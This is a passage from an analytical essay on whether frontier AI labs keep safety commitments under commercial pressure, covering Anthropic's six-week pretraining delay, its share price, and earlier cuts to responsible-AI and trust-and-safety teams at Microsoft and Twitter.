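Eleven weeks after Sacks's dare, Anthropic partly met it. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

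Anthropic's pause on general releases could reduce revenue sooner than the training delay would, because a model that has not begun training wouldn't have earned anything for months.

The staff transfers may turn out to set Anthropic back more than any other measure. Over the preceding months it had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, Nolan reports. The first group's transfers are indefinite, so they will keep slowing its progress after the delay ends. Anthropic could also easily reverse them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did so quietly.

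How far the delay sets Anthropic back depends on what it does in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, stopping completely for six weeks would lose as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks the year before. But Anthropic hasn't stopped completely, and it can use the computing power for something else.

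Several readers raised this point in comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's protections for staff who report breaches make exposure more plausible, but only if enough staff know the original schedule.

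A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its safety problems that autumn and that Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind. On this account, Anthropic could wait because its competitors had already slowed down. That fits the race models very well and, if it is right, the delay is little evidence of what Anthropic would do with a rival close behind.

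Anthropic was also under attack from people who used to approve of it. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a few days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. If the company feared losing researchers, delaying training and moving many staff to safety work would be a sensible response. A new Congress was also about to take office, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that calls for new restrictions were growing.

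Anthropic could have had all these motives at once, and conviction could have been one of them. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that aren't obvious from outside. The delay could be an example of the first or the last. It counts in Anthropic's favor that no law or clause of its own policy clearly obliged it to wait, and that it had dropped its promise to pause only nine months earlier.

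### Why the jump in Anthropic's shares proves little

Anthropic's shares were up 7 percent on the morning of November 30 and closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, which reached $1.42 trillion, according to Jeong (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. This would support the Race to the Top if investors were rewarding the six-week delay, but that may not be why the shares rose.

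But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that the shares had also risen 10.98 percent on the previous trading day, before the announcement. They had fallen below their issue price of $83 during the week before, and Jeong thinks bargain hunters were partly responsible for the gain on November 30. Investors had only six earlier days of trading to compare it with, far too few to tell an unusual movement from an ordinary one. By early December the shares had risen 56 percent in six days, according to *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026).

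Other companies' shares also rose on November 30. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, gained 7.4 percent. Investors may have been optimistic about AI in general, or thought a slower Anthropic would help Google. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Some buyers may therefore have been responding to evidence of its models' capabilities rather than to its caution.

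The rise makes it harder to argue that shareholders will always punish a delay. To learn more, we would need to see how they react to several delays, preferably including one that lets a competitor take the lead.

### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

No leading lab's funding has yet collapsed. The nearest precedent comes from the large technology companies, which cut many jobs in 2022 and 2023 after interest rates rose and advertising weakened. Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter all reduced their responsible-AI teams, as Criddle and Murgia reported in the Financial Times in March 2023. Several also cut trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abuse, fraud and illegal content.

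Twitter came closest to a true financial shock. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 in a deal that left the company with about $13 billion of debt, and within days he laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15 percent of its staff and that front-line moderators were the least affected. The team that studied bias in Twitter's algorithms lost almost all its members.

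The protection didn't last. By May 2023, the company's trust-and-safety staff had shrunk by 30 percent since the purchase, and its safety engineers had fallen from 279 to 55, according to company figures published by Australia's online safety regulator. Users can't see when work on abuse-detection software stops, though they quickly notice when nobody removes abusive posts.

Advertisers cut their spending on Twitter in response, and in July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had dropped by about half. He still didn't rebuild the department. A shortage of cash can't fully explain this, because keeping advertisers would have been worth far more than the salaries saved. Musk believed that Twitter had been removing too much content, so he made the cuts partly on principle.

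Although Microsoft had plenty of cash, it eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply its AI principles, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Schiffer and Newton reported in Platformer in March 2023 that the team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. An executive had told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it was investing more in responsible AI overall.

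Competition probably drove Microsoft's cuts more than the slump that seemed to explain them. The company kept the office that set policy but lost the people who applied that policy to particular products, much as employers in the 1930s kept their workers' councils but stopped consulting them. An AI lab could similarly keep its safety framework while dismissing the people who carry out the tests.

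These teams are an imperfect guide to what labs would do today. Most of them worked on moderation, fairness and product design, and their companies had not built their brands on preventing catastrophes. A frontier lab also relies on some of its safety researchers to make its models useful, so those researchers should be better protected than Microsoft's ethicists were.

### How exposed the labs are now

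Liu reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second. The company was spending nearly three dollars for every dollar of revenue. At the second-quarter rate, it would lose about $49 billion a year, although some of that may be non-cash expenses, such as shares given to employees. By putting off its stock market listing, OpenAI also gave up one way to raise the money.

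Anthropic is in a much stronger position, having raised $81 billion in its public offering, the largest on record. But its cash covers only about a sixth of its computing commitments. It can meet them if revenue keeps growing fast, or if investors and lenders keep funding it. Google DeepMind is less exposed than either, since its parent company has a very profitable advertising business.

The labs also depend on companies that borrow to build data centers for them. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said share prices depended on AI delivering the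 profits investors expect.

Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a lab that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the lab's growth disappoints, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its investment, and it has less to invest in other labs. A shock at one company could therefore reach most labs within months, and researchers would then lose much of their power to punish a lab by leaving.

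Investors have shown some signs of nervousness. In November the S&P 500 fell 3.1 percent and the Nasdaq 3.8 percent, their worst November since 2008. Jeong attributes this partly to doubts about the returns on AI investment, possible interest rate rises and uncertainty about Nvidia's management. These falls are still much smaller than the collapse in share prices during the Depression.

### Comparing the cases with the theory

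In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it voluntarily delayed a model. The simple theory can explain both decisions, because in that theory it matters whether a cost is lasting or temporary. A firm that breaks a promise when its cost rises permanently may still keep it through a larger but brief rise. The six-week delay was closer to a one-time cost, whereas the old promise could have held Anthropic back for years. OpenAI's two-week pause fits the same pattern.

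The Pentagon dispute fits the model less well. The designation had no end date, and a safety reputation is supposed to win the government's goodwill. Anthropic might still have benefited commercially if researchers and other customers valued its limits enough, but nobody has shown that they did. Adding some conviction to the model would explain the dispute, but this may be too easy a fix, since enough conviction can explain any sacrifice.

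Twitter contradicts the theory in the opposite way. Its advertisers reacted quickly to what they saw as a breach, and their reaction cost the company money, as the theory predicts, but the owner did not change course. The threat of losing cooperation restrains only managers who believe it and care about the loss. This matters for labs with powerful founders, who may keep an unprofitable practice or drop a profitable one.

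There is some evidence that rivals' behavior affects labs more than the promises labs make to each other. OpenAI slowed down after accidents, and Anthropic delayed after OpenAI had lost time. The joint statements of September had no effect that outsiders can measure. But two labs over a few months are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic says it would have waited for its own reasons.

OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence in these cases that a written rule can help. The Critical threshold existed before anyone knew which model would reach it, and OpenAI had to say publicly that Astra might have reached it. But the hack happened at almost the same time, so we can't tell whether the rule would have been enough on its own.

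Both labs also made their sacrifices while investors were still funding them, so they resemble the welfare employers of 1930 more than those of 1932.
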